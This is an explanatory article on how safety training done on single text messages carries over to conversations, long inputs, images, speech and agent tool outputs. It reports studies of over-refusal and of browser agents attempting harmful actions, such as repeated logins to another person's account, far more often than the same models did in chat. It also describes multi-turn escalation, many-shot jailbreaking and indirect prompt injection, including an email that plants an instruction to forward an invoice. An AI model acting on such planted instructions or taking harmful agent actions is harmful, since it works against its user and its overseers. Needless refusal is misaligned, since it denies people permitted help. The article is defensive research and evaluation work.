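# How safety training on single-turn text carries over to conversations, long contexts, images, audio and agent tool outputs

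## What single-turn text datasets contain and what they leave out

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model trained only on books and web pages hasn't been taught to treat a request for a poison differently from a request for a recipe, so developers add a later stage, called safety training, that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Much of the published material for this stage consists of single-turn text datasets, which are collections of harmful or adversarial requests, each a single text message, used to train or test refusals.

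People also hold long conversations with models, paste in whole books, send photographs, speak aloud, and give tasks to agents, which are programs in which a model reads web pages and operates software on someone's behalf. An interaction surface is any route by which input reaches a model. Transfer is a change in behaviour on one surface that comes from training on another. How far refusals transfer from single text messages to other surfaces depends first of all on what those messages contain.

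### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. People write some of the requests used for this training, and other models generate the rest in bulk. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, an open corpus of 262,000 examples that mixes plain harmful requests with disguised ones. The disguises follow tactics that users had tried, but three language models wrote the text, and according to the paper it does not fully resemble what users write.

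Developers then pair each request with a preferred answer that declines and sometimes a rejected answer that complies. For its model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA wrote a policy for how safe answers should read, then used a content-moderation classifier to remove unsafe ones.

The last step is fine-tuning, which can be done in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a request and its preferred answer, making that answer more probable. Preference optimisation also uses the rejected answer, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to it. A variant uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and trains the main model towards answers that score well. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained to compare two candidate answers and score each from one to five for helpfulness, on data that included a synthetic safety blend.

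Adversarial training adds jailbreaks, which are requests altered to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The amount of data can be small. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) kept only cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They trained each model to respond to the disguised request with its own refusal of the plain one. On one test set, the share of successful jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. This over-refusal is a common side effect of safety training, and the usual remedy is to add harmless lookalikes with helpful answers to the training data.

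### The standard collections

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a training record as a triple of a harmful request, a preferred safe response and a rejected response. The request is typically a sentence or two long, and its text contains all of the harmful intent.

Test datasets store labels instead of paired answers. Three of them appear throughout the literature. One is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Researchers still use it. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) grades 520 AdvBench responses for each model it compares. Many AdvBench requests are near-duplicates, so some researchers use a cleaned subset of 50.

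*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are self-contained text requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background text that the request refers to, and 110 come with an image. HarmBench therefore goes beyond standalone text requests, but each behaviour is still one request from one user.

JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), contains 100 harmful behaviours, 45 of them from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to test for over-refusal. Every row has five fields: a name for the misuse, the request, the opening of a compliant answer, a policy category, and the dataset the request came from. No field holds earlier messages, an image, or the identity of whoever wrote the text.

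Researchers built these three datasets as tests, but the requests often end up in training data. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 behaviours and forbid tuning on them. Irpan and colleagues drew their training examples from HarmBench, and *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 HarmBench requests for training and a separate 100 for testing. Keeping the two sets separate guards against memorised requests, but it cannot reveal weaknesses on other kinds of input, such as conversations or images, because both sets have the same format.

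### Why developers reuse old data

Safety data is easy to reuse in a model's successor. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, reports that its safety examples were "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the mix, meaning they could be added or removed with little effect on other skills. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the recipe and much of its data to a new model family, and *Olmo 3* (2025) kept the same safety tests for the next generation, which at least makes the scores comparable across generations. WildJailbreak has been reused more widely. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reused its harmful requests with eight newly generated answers to each, and *ReSI* (2026) starts from its training portion for models of two other families.

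Reusing the old answers as well saves a developer the work of generating and checking new ones, but Irpan and colleagues describe two ways those answers can go stale. The developer's guidelines may have changed since the answers were written, or the answers may come from a weaker model and make the new model worse. Their evidence for the second harm is mixed. Old answers did hurt when the task was to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. In the jailbreak experiments, where the old answers came from a model only one generation back, they were sometimes worse than fresh ones and sometimes better. Fresh answers fix staleness, but the request is still one text message with nothing before it.

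### Four surfaces outside the record

| Surface and its typical attack | What reaches the model | What a single-turn record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: multi-turn escalation | Several messages and the model's own replies | History |
| Long context: many-shot jailbreaking | A very long input full of examples | Length |
| Image or audio | Pictures, or speech in place of typed words | Modality |
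| Agent tool output: indirect prompt injection | Web pages, files and results that others wrote | Source |

Multi-turn escalation is a jailbreak that spreads a harmful goal over several messages, most of which look harmless alone. At each turn the model responds to everything so far, including its own earlier replies. A fixed dataset can't supply those replies in advance because they depend on the model under attack. Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, took 149 successful automated escalations against Llama 3.1 8B and scored each user message by itself with a detector designed for single prompts. The detector distinguished these attacks from ordinary conversations no better than chance, though it did clearly better on human-written attacks. Newer collections, such as the one in *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), store whole conversations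 for this reason.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It exploits an ability that developers want, which is picking up a pattern from examples in the input and continuing it. A dataset record one sentence long cannot show a model what hundreds of such examples look like. Tests on short inputs also provide little evidence about the danger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) included a short version of the idea among eight attacks on three small models. When another language model graded the answers, the attack succeeded on none of 50 requests against Llama 2, one against Qwen3 and 22 against Vicuna. Vicuna, an older model, had complied with 12 of the 50 when asked plainly.

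An image can contain the words of a request, or the one detail that makes an innocent sentence harmful. In one HarmBench behaviour, the text asks how to open "this lock" and only the photograph shows which lock. Speech adds an accent, a tone and background noise to the words. HarmBench's categories cover images but not audio, so a developer who tests on all three standard collections still hasn't tested any spoken requests.

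Agent tool outputs bring in text from people outside the conversation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes an agent as a loop in which the model reads the task, retrieves information, plans, picks a tool, runs it, reads the result and repeats. An attacker can insert text into this loop by publishing a page the agent will retrieve, controlling a tool it calls, writing to its stored memory, or sending it messages from another agent. The page, the tool, the memory and the other agent are each a channel, meaning a source that untrusted text appears to come from. A single-turn record has only one channel, the user's message.

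Developers do train models on inputs other than single-turn text, often to improve competence. The recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano includes 12,000 questions over long sets of documents, about 3,000 tasks with complex instructions across several turns, and some 1,700 tool-use tasks in simulated offices and banks. All of these reward the model for getting the task right. A model can therefore become very good at following a long conversation or acting on a tool's output while getting most of its practice at declining requests from other data. There are theoretical reasons to expect this mismatch to matter in practice and others to expect that it won't, so the question has to be tested empirically.

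### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections call for different training data, although public discussion often conflates them. In a jailbreak, the user types, photographs or speaks a request to get a harmful answer. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or tool result. The agent then follows those instructions while working for the user, who never saw them.

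Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, and one message from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. Forwarding an invoice is ordinary office work, and the agent should do it if the user asks. The instruction is an attack only because it came from a stranger instead of the user. A model could learn to refuse every request in AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench without learning anything about whether to follow instructions in an email.

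The right response also differs. Refusal training rewards a model for declining a request, but an agent that declines here fails its user, who still wants the summary. The agent should ignore the planted instruction and finish the job. Adding invoice-forwarding to the list of harmful requests wouldn't help, because the model would then refuse users who legitimately asked for it. The threats overlap when a planted instruction asks for something plainly harmful, such as malicious code, and refusal training may give some protection in those cases.

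### Counting success

Nearly all the evidence on transfer is reported as an attack success rate (ASR). This is the share of attacks, or of targeted harmful behaviours, that a judge (a person or model) counts as successful within a stated number of attempts, called the budget. Whether the rate is a share of attacks or of behaviours matters a good deal.

The same experiment can give two correct attack success rates (ASRs), depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per behaviour. For example, a tester might make ten attempts at each of ten harmful behaviours. If the model complies three times with one behaviour, once each with three others, and never with the remaining six, the ASR per attempt is 6 out of 100, or 6%. The ASR per behaviour, where one success is enough, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

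Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that the attack success rate usually counts behaviours, despite its name, and that researchers often don't state how many attempts lie behind it. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also measured the effect on Llama 2, a model from 2023, using another language model as the grader. The grader found no successes when Llama 2 answered each of 50 unmodified requests once. After 100 answers to each request, it found at least one success for 25 of the 50, or 50%, while an informal reading by hand put the share at 42%. Llama 2 is old, but the formula applies to any model whose answers vary between attempts.

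The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more. In the same study, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked only that the response contained no stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes against Vicuna were only the request translated back into English. Chao and colleagues had already found that a phrase-matching judge agreed with human experts on only 56% of 300 cases, compared with about 90% for the best language models they tried.

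Comparisons between surfaces have both problems. If testers allow one try in a single message and ten in a conversation, part of the difference in results comes from the extra tries. A judge may also be more accurate on one kind of transcript than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each comply with exactly half of the attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other.

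## Theoretical reasons to expect transfer or failure

Single-turn text examples contain no earlier conversation, long context, images, audio or tool outputs. These gaps don't matter if a model learns to recognise a harmful request by its meaning, which stays the same when the request is spoken or comes at the end of a long conversation. But a model may instead learn a narrower rule, such as declining short typed messages that contain alarming words, and then the gaps matter a great deal. We can use theory to work out what would have to hold for single-turn training to be enough, but not to determine which of these a given model has learned.

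### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Much of the discussion of why refusals fail goes back to *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), which proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and these aims conflict on some requests. For example, ordinary text rarely continues with a refusal after an agreeable opening, so a model trained to predict text is more likely to comply once its reply has begun that way. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. An attack that used an agreeable opening got harmful answers to 7 of them, while a nearly identical attack with a neutral opening got 2.

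The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more kinds of input than its safety training does, so the model may understand and act on inputs unlike any safety example. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with 32 requests written in a computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave a harmful answer to one. GPT-4, the more capable model, gave harmful answers to 11.

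Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would fix neither problem. A common form of safety training penalises a model for drifting too far from its original text predictions, which builds the conflict into the objective. More capable models can also handle new kinds of input, which safety training then has to cover. Training against known attacks didn't seem to give much protection against others. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused nearly every role-play attack in the study, yet for each of the 32 requests at least one other attack worked.

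Those models are long out of date, and their developers disclosed so little about the training that the explanations could be confirmed only indirectly. But *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) still uses both explanations, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes mismatched generalisation to safety training that overfits the patterns in its limited data.

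*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test because the experimenters chose the safety data. They trained a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt. Most other kinds then became easier to exploit, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Oddly, the training helped more with complete requests than with unfinished ones. The proposed explanation is competing objectives, since an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently.

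### What each explanation predicts

Wei and colleagues tested single messages and left conversations as an open question, but their explanations extend naturally to the four surfaces.

In a conversation, competing objectives should make refusal harder after several cooperative replies, since a sudden refusal breaks the pattern. Mismatched generalisation also predicts weaker refusals, because the safety data contained no conversation histories. Both explanations predict weaker refusals in long contexts too. A long run of compliant examples brings the model's tendency to continue a pattern into conflict with its training to refuse, and it is also far longer than anything in a single-turn dataset. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* mentions a lack of long-context samples in later training as a probable cause of failure.

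Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation lead to different predictions for images and speech. A spoken request creates the same conflict between helpfulness and safety as a typed one, so competing objectives alone gives no reason to expect more failures. Mismatched generalisation does, provided the model understands speech well. A model that understands speech poorly may look safe because it misses the request, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with encoded text. Low attack success on a new kind of input is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the model also performs well on harmless tasks with that input.

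These explanations apply less well to agent tool outputs. An instruction planted in a tool output is often harmless in itself, so there may be no safety objective competing with helpfulness and no learned refusal to carry over.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If mismatched generalisation is the main problem, adding safety examples for the type of input that training neglected should close most of the gap. If competing objectives are the main problem, some of the gap should remain even with those examples. It's easy to fit either explanation to a successful jailbreak after the fact, and neither predicts how large a gap will be.

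### Equal training loss, unequal conversations

Li and colleagues, who developed the TRACE training method, define trajectory risk as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of T turns. A model that averages two unsafe replies per ten-turn conversation has a trajectory risk of 2. The ASR for conversations, which is the chance of at least one unsafe reply, can never exceed the trajectory risk.

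Training loss, the score that training tries to minimise, depends only on how a model behaves on the training examples. Li and colleagues imagine two models that respond identically to every training request. An attacker opens with a message longer than any of those requests, so every history in the conversation lies outside the training set. One model always replies safely to such histories and the other always replies unsafely. The two models have the same training loss, but over a conversation of T turns their trajectory risks are 0 and T.

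Real networks don't behave this arbitrarily on new inputs, and Li and colleagues don't claim they do. The construction proves only that a low loss doesn't by itself guarantee how a model will behave on unseen histories. This is equally true of a model trained on a finite set of conversations. The case for multi-turn training data therefore also depends on the training conversations resembling the ones attackers will create.

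A low loss can also hide a weakness within a single reply. Suppose the rejected answer in preference optimisation has two words, and the original model begins with the first of them half the time. Training could greatly lower the loss by cutting that to 1%, without changing how likely the second word is to follow the first. The model would then rarely begin the harmful answer itself, but would be as likely as before to finish it if something else supplied the first word.

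Small risks also add up over turns. If the chance of an unsafe reply is at least p at every turn, given that all earlier replies were safe, then the chance of at least one unsafe reply in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p = 0.05 and T = 10, this lower bound is about 40%.

This resembles the formula for repeated attempts at a single message. Ten separate attempts, each with a 5% chance of producing an unsafe reply, also give about a 40% chance of at least one, so compounding alone doesn't make a conversation more dangerous than the same number of retries. The turns needn't be independent, but each must have at least a 5% chance of an unsafe reply when all earlier replies were safe. That chance could fall below 5% if the model becomes more cautious after detecting an attack.

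### A bound on risk after single-turn training

Li and colleagues also derived conditions under which single-turn training limits risk in conversation. Their analysis works with tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. At each point in a reply, some possible next tokens would lead to unsafe content, and their combined probability is the unsafe probability at that point. Li and colleagues match points in a conversation to points in training examples whose requests have the same harmful intent. They then prove that

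R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))]B + L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Trajectory risk of the trained model |
| B | Risk budget: the original model's unsafe probabilities, added up over all risky points in the conversations |
| ρ | Coverage: the share of B at points with a matching training example on which training achieved the suppression Δ |
| Δ | Suppression: training cut the unsafe probability at the matching example to at most e^(−Δ) of its original value |
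| ε | Transfer slack: moving between a conversation and its matching example can worsen the comparison by a factor of up to e^ε |
| L | Leakage: increases in unsafe probability at uncovered points |

The proof compares the original and trained models at each covered point. In the conversation, the trained model's unsafe probability is at most e^ε times its unsafe probability at the matching training example. At that example, training has cut the unsafe probability to at most e^(−Δ) times the original model's. The original model's unsafe probability there is at most e^ε times its unsafe probability in the conversation. Multiplying these factors shows that the trained model's unsafe probability in the conversation is at most e^(2ε − Δ) times the original model's. The slack ε counts twice because the comparison goes from the conversation to the training example and back. Uncovered points keep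 their original risk, plus any leakage.

Suppose training examples cover 80% of the budget (ρ = 0.8) and training cut unsafe probability to about a twentieth of its earlier value (Δ = 3). Let ε = 0.5, which allows a factor of about 1.65 for each crossing. Then e^(2ε − Δ) = e^(−2), or about 0.14, and the bracketed term is about 0.31. The trained model's risk is therefore at most 31% of the budget, plus leakage.

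If ε rises to 1.5, each crossing contributes a factor of about 4.5, and the two multiply to about 20, which cancels the twentyfold suppression. The bracket becomes 1 and the guarantee vanishes, although the model is just as safe on its training examples as before. Stronger suppression could restore the guarantee, but it can't make up for missing coverage. Even if training eliminated every unsafe token at the matching examples, the bracket would fall only to 1 − ρ, or 0.2 here.

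The budget B applies the original model's probabilities to the conversations that the trained model has with an attacker. The original model might have had quite different conversations, so a result below B doesn't prove that training reduced risk relative to the original model. B also adds up probabilities over tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns. If B were 40 in a ten-turn conversation, 31% of it would be a limit of about 12 unsafe replies, which is more than the conversation contains. The bound limits ASR only if the whole right-hand side is below 1.

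The transfer assumption, which sets ε, also needs checking. Researchers could check it directly once they had decided which tokens count as unsafe and which training example matches each point. A looser matching rule covers more conversations but allows a larger ε. Li and colleagues didn't estimate coverage, slack or leakage. Their single-turn training reduced measured ASR in conversations, which is consistent with favourable values of these quantities but isn't enough to determine them.

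The slack may grow as a conversation goes on. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that models drift steadily away from refusal-related internal representations during structured attacks. An adaptive attacker might also steer towards topics with no matching example, lowering ρ and raising L at the same time.

The theorem covers only text conversations. Extending it to images would require evidence that a photograph and its matching text request have similar probabilities of producing an unsafe response. Extending it to planted instructions would be harder, because the matching relies on a shared harmful intent, and many planted instructions have no harmful intent.

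### Does protection survive longer inputs?

Two theoretical results about length lead to different predictions. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Safety training gives the bad source a small weight, α. Reading a prompt changes the weights, much as new evidence changes a belief. Each sentence typical of the bad source raises that source's log-odds by at least β on average, where β measures how distinguishable the two sources are.

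It follows that for any α above zero, a prompt of roughly log(1/α)/β sentences, plus a few smaller terms, can bring out the bad behaviour. This is discouraging for developers because the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If β is 5, at the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. They also found hints that safety training lowers α while raising β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, though they leave this as a conjecture.

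Their result for conversations is more encouraging. A model's own safe replies count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so an attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt. This is one way the chance of failure could fall from turn to turn instead of staying above a fixed minimum. The protection should be weaker against multi-turn escalation, because the early messages give the model nothing to refuse.

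The argument depends on the two-source picture, which is a simplification. Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, a 2023 model, using separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the bad source. They studied disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the results may not apply to requests for dangerous help.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, give a reason to expect training on short attacks to transfer to longer ones. They studied attacks that add a machine-generated string to a harmful request. For a simplified one-layer model solving regression problems, they proved a bound on error that grows with the ratio of the square root of the attack's length to the length used in training. Keeping the same bound against attacks four times as long therefore requires training strings only twice as long.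 In their experiments on five open models, training with 20-token strings reduced the success of attacks with strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

These results are compatible because Wolf and colleagues ask whether some sufficiently long prompt can defeat a fixed model, while Fu and colleagues ask how quickly protection weakens as one family of attack gets longer. Even 120 tokens is only about a paragraph, and the longer strings worked in the same way as the shorter ones. Fu and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for transfer across moderate differences in length, but much weaker evidence about a context filled with hundreds of examples of compliance.

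### The case for a shared language space

The most direct argument that safety training on text could be enough starts from how developers build multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues studied models with three parts. An encoder turns an image into numbers, and a projection layer converts them into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the text and writes the answer.

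Any harmful answer therefore comes from the language model, whatever the input. If text training taught the language model to avoid harmful content regardless of what came before, the protection should extend to images and to any other modality connected in the same way. This would save a lot of work, because developers can't collect safety examples for every combination of text, image and sound.

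The argument for transfer depends on what the training changes. Chakraborty and colleagues used unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of harmful answers while teaching refusals and preserving normal answers to harmless requests. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on refusals makes a model memorise particular prompts and answers, so it fails on unfamiliar prompts. Their experiments with two small vision-language models favoured text-only unlearning. If their explanation is right, standard refusal training is less likely to transfer.

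Research on models' internal representations supports the premise of a shared space. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models represent inputs with similar meanings near one another across languages and modalities. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes partly shared structure even between language and vision models trained separately.

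*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the idea as a theorem about speech. Suppose a model's internal representations of typed and spoken inputs with the same content differ by at most δ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. The probability of any kind of output, including unsafe output, then differs between the two by at most √(δ/2). If δ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so a model that gives unsafe answers to 5% of typed requests does so for at most 15% of spoken ones. If δ reaches 2, the limit is 100 points, which any two probabilities satisfy.

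The same inequality means that weaknesses also transfer from text to speech, which is the "curse" in the title. With δ at 0.02, a jailbreak that works 60% of the time in text must work at least 50% of the time when spoken. In a system that transcribes speech perfectly before the language model sees it, δ is zero and the text model's strengths and weaknesses carry over in full. A shared space can therefore make a model about as safe in speech as in text, but no safer. The theorem covers only speech with the same content as the text, so it doesn't apply to attacks that rely on tone or noise.

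It is uncertain how closely real models meet the condition. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) cites evidence that representations of different modalities often occupy separate regions. Even close representations may not be enough for transfer. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that speech and text aligned well in a model's middle layers, but accuracy in one task category was 37.6 percentage points lower for speech than for the same questions in text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals in ten vision-language models depended mainly on the text of the request, even though images and text passed through the same language model.

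Transfer can be uneven within text as well. A refusal direction is a direction in a model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, took such directions from several languages and tested whether each could control refusals in the others. On Qwen2.5-14B, directions worked across a broad range of languages if they came from a language in which the model already refused reliably, but not if they came from one with very weak refusals. Geometric similarity between directions only partly predicted whether they would transfer. This suggests that how far images and speech share a space with text is also a matter of degree.

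The hypothesis is less useful for conversations, long documents and most tool outputs. These are already text, so they need no conversion into language space, and their difficulties come from history, length and source. For planted instructions, a shared space might even be a disadvantage. A request to forward an invoice can have the same meaning whether it comes from the user or a stranger, and a model that represented only the meaning would not record who asked.

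## The same request in one message, in a conversation and in an agent task

Paired tests measure how much a model's safety behaviour differs between settings by keeping the model and the harmful goal fixed while changing the setting. A tester might ask a model for a phishing email in one message, work towards the same email over six messages, and then tell an agent built on the same model to write and send it. If the model refuses the single message but complies in the conversation and the agent task, its refusal hasn't carried over to those settings.

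It's hard to compare the same request across settings without changing anything else. A conversation contains text that the single message lacks, and an agent needs details such as a recipient's address. Allowing more attempts in one setting than another, or judging the responses inconsistently, can also create an apparent gap between settings or widen a real one.

### From one message to several turns

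Song and colleagues built MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations covering 2,665 distinct harmful intents. Each conversation has two to six user messages, all written in advance. The model being tested generates its own replies, but the user messages don't change in response, as a human red-teamer's would.

Song and colleagues used a separate attack generator to write single adversarial messages with the same intents as these conversations. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages succeeded least, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. A developer who ranked risks by single-message tests alone could therefore neglect categories where the model is vulnerable in conversation.

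These figures probably overstate the gap. Song and colleagues kept a generated conversation only if it succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several open models and judges, which favors the conversations in this comparison. Picking out the five lowest categories adds another bias, because some of them probably scored low partly by chance and would tend to score higher on any second test, with or without more turns.

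A smaller experiment in the same paper is less exposed to these biases. Song and colleagues chose 50 new harmful requests unlike those in MultiBreak and used their generators to turn them into conversations. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the original single messages succeeded 8.0% of the time, conversations of two to six turns 20.8%, and conversations of seven to ten turns 14.8%. The shorter conversations raised the success rate over single messages by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and by 2.8 for a small DeepSeek model. With 50 requests, a rate of 8% is only four successes, so these differences are imprecise. The generators had also learned to write attacks, whereas the single messages came unaltered from an existing dataset, so better-written attacks may explain part of even this smaller gap.

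In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give harmful replies as conversations get longer. They started from 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, and had commercial models write conversations of two, four, six and eight turns around each. They then tested 17 models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. All 17 gave harmful replies more often at eight turns than in a single message. The table shows the share of harmful replies for five of them.

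| Model | One message | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 13.3% | 25.5% | 47.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

GPT-4o's rate rose by 20 points between one message and two turns, then by only 15 over the next six turns. InternVL3 8B's rate had almost reached its maximum by four turns. Zhu and colleagues also found requests that succeeded at two and eight turns but failed at four and six. These models' safeguards don't seem to wear down steadily as a conversation gets longer.

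Besides changing the length, Zhu and colleagues built jailbreak techniques into the conversations, and they edited conversations in which the assistant had refused to keep the risk in place. Wolf and colleagues proposed a theory in which a model's own earlier refusals help keep it safe. If they are right, the editing removed a protection that real conversations would often have. Zhu and colleagues themselves note that leftover refusals can remind a model of its safety rules.

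The choice of requests probably widened the gap too. Zhu and colleagues took many of them from existing datasets, choosing ones that three small models had already blocked. Models will tend to look safe when tested on such requests as single messages. Some of the increase may also come from models dropping disclaimers as a conversation goes on, because the judge counted replies to medical, financial and legal questions as unsafe if they lacked a warning that they weren't professional advice. In one category, satire, harmful replies became less common in conversation.

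### Extra tries and lenient judges

Testers run each scripted conversation once, but many multi-turn attacks adapt. They retry after a refusal, go back a few turns, or start again with a new approach, so their success rates depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how the attack budget affects success rates. It tested five published multi-turn escalation methods on 159 HarmBench behaviours against four models, the most recent of which was GPT-5. Each method first ran with its original settings, for up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then all five ran with the same limits of ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, these limits lowered the success rates of four methods by 6 to 35 points and changed the fifth's by less than a point.

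The judge mattered even more for some methods. Each method had come with its own judge, and Zhang and colleagues compared the reported rates with the rates when three judges had to agree. The highest reported rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 20.8% for the same replies. With both the limits and the three judges, the five rates on GPT-5 ranged from 7.6% to 25.2%, compared with 24.1% to 81.1% originally. The method that had ranked first dropped to third, and the one that had ranked last rose to second.

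Requiring three judges to agree can also undercount successes, because one mistaken judge is enough to reject a real one. The lower figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating how often GPT-5 fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested only conversations, so we can't use their results to measure how much of the gap between one message and many comes from extra search, but they do show that the effect can be large enough to matter. Song and colleagues also found a large effect when they repeated their scripted conversations up to ten times against Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate rose from 68.2% to 93.8%. That 26-point increase came entirely from retries and is twice the gap between single messages and conversations for the same model on the 50 new requests. A fair test would give the single message as many tries as the conversation.

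Zhu and colleagues gave each script one try per model, so more tries at test time can't explain their results. In MultiBreak, most of the searching happened before testing, when Song and colleagues were deciding which conversations to keep.

Measured failure rates in scripted conversations also depend on which model judges the replies. Song and colleagues ran an older collection of conversations against GPT-5 and had two models judge the replies. One judge counted 0.6% of the attacks as successful and the other 51.9%. On 880 conversations that the team built for newer targets, the two judges put GPT-5's failure rate at 32.4% and 54.9%. People checked a sample of judgements for five other models. For the small DeepSeek model, they agreed with one judge on only 13.4% of replies and with the other on 77.2%, but the second judge flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. GPT-5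 clearly fails in some conversations, but it's hard to say how often.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *M2S* that multi-turn jailbreaks often still work when condensed into one message. These attacks must therefore succeed partly because of how models respond to their content, and not only because the content is spread over several turns.

### Browser agents built on 2024 models

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports an early paired test of agents. Its test set, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful behaviours, each in a chat version and a browser version. In 47, the agent has to write harmful content and spread it, for example by email. The other 53 involve harmful actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. Kumar and colleagues built imitation websites for 77 of the behaviours so that the agents couldn't affect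 real people.

Kumar and colleagues asked for each behaviour directly, without a jailbreak. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours in chat and 74% as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% as an agent, and agents built on six other models attempted between 10% and 25%. The judge assessed whether an agent attempted the harm, so an agent couldn't seem safe just by being incompetent. They also checked that every agent could complete ten harmless tasks.

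They then tested two possible causes, long inputs and access to tools. Placing the contents of a web page, about 25,000 tokens, before each chat request made only Gemini 1.5 noticeably less safe. Giving the models tools in an otherwise ordinary chat left them about as safe as before. Neither change alone reproduced GPT-4o's behaviour as an agent.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added agent components to GPT-4o one at a time to find which ones make web agents more vulnerable. They ran each of ten harmful requests three times, so a single run changes the refusal rate by 3.3 percentage points. The table shows how often the model clearly refused and stopped.

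| Setting | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 100% |
| The system prompt, which usually contains only general instructions, also states the user's goal | 93.3% |
| The model also chooses its actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
| The model also receives a running record of its actions and the pages it has seen | 53.3% |

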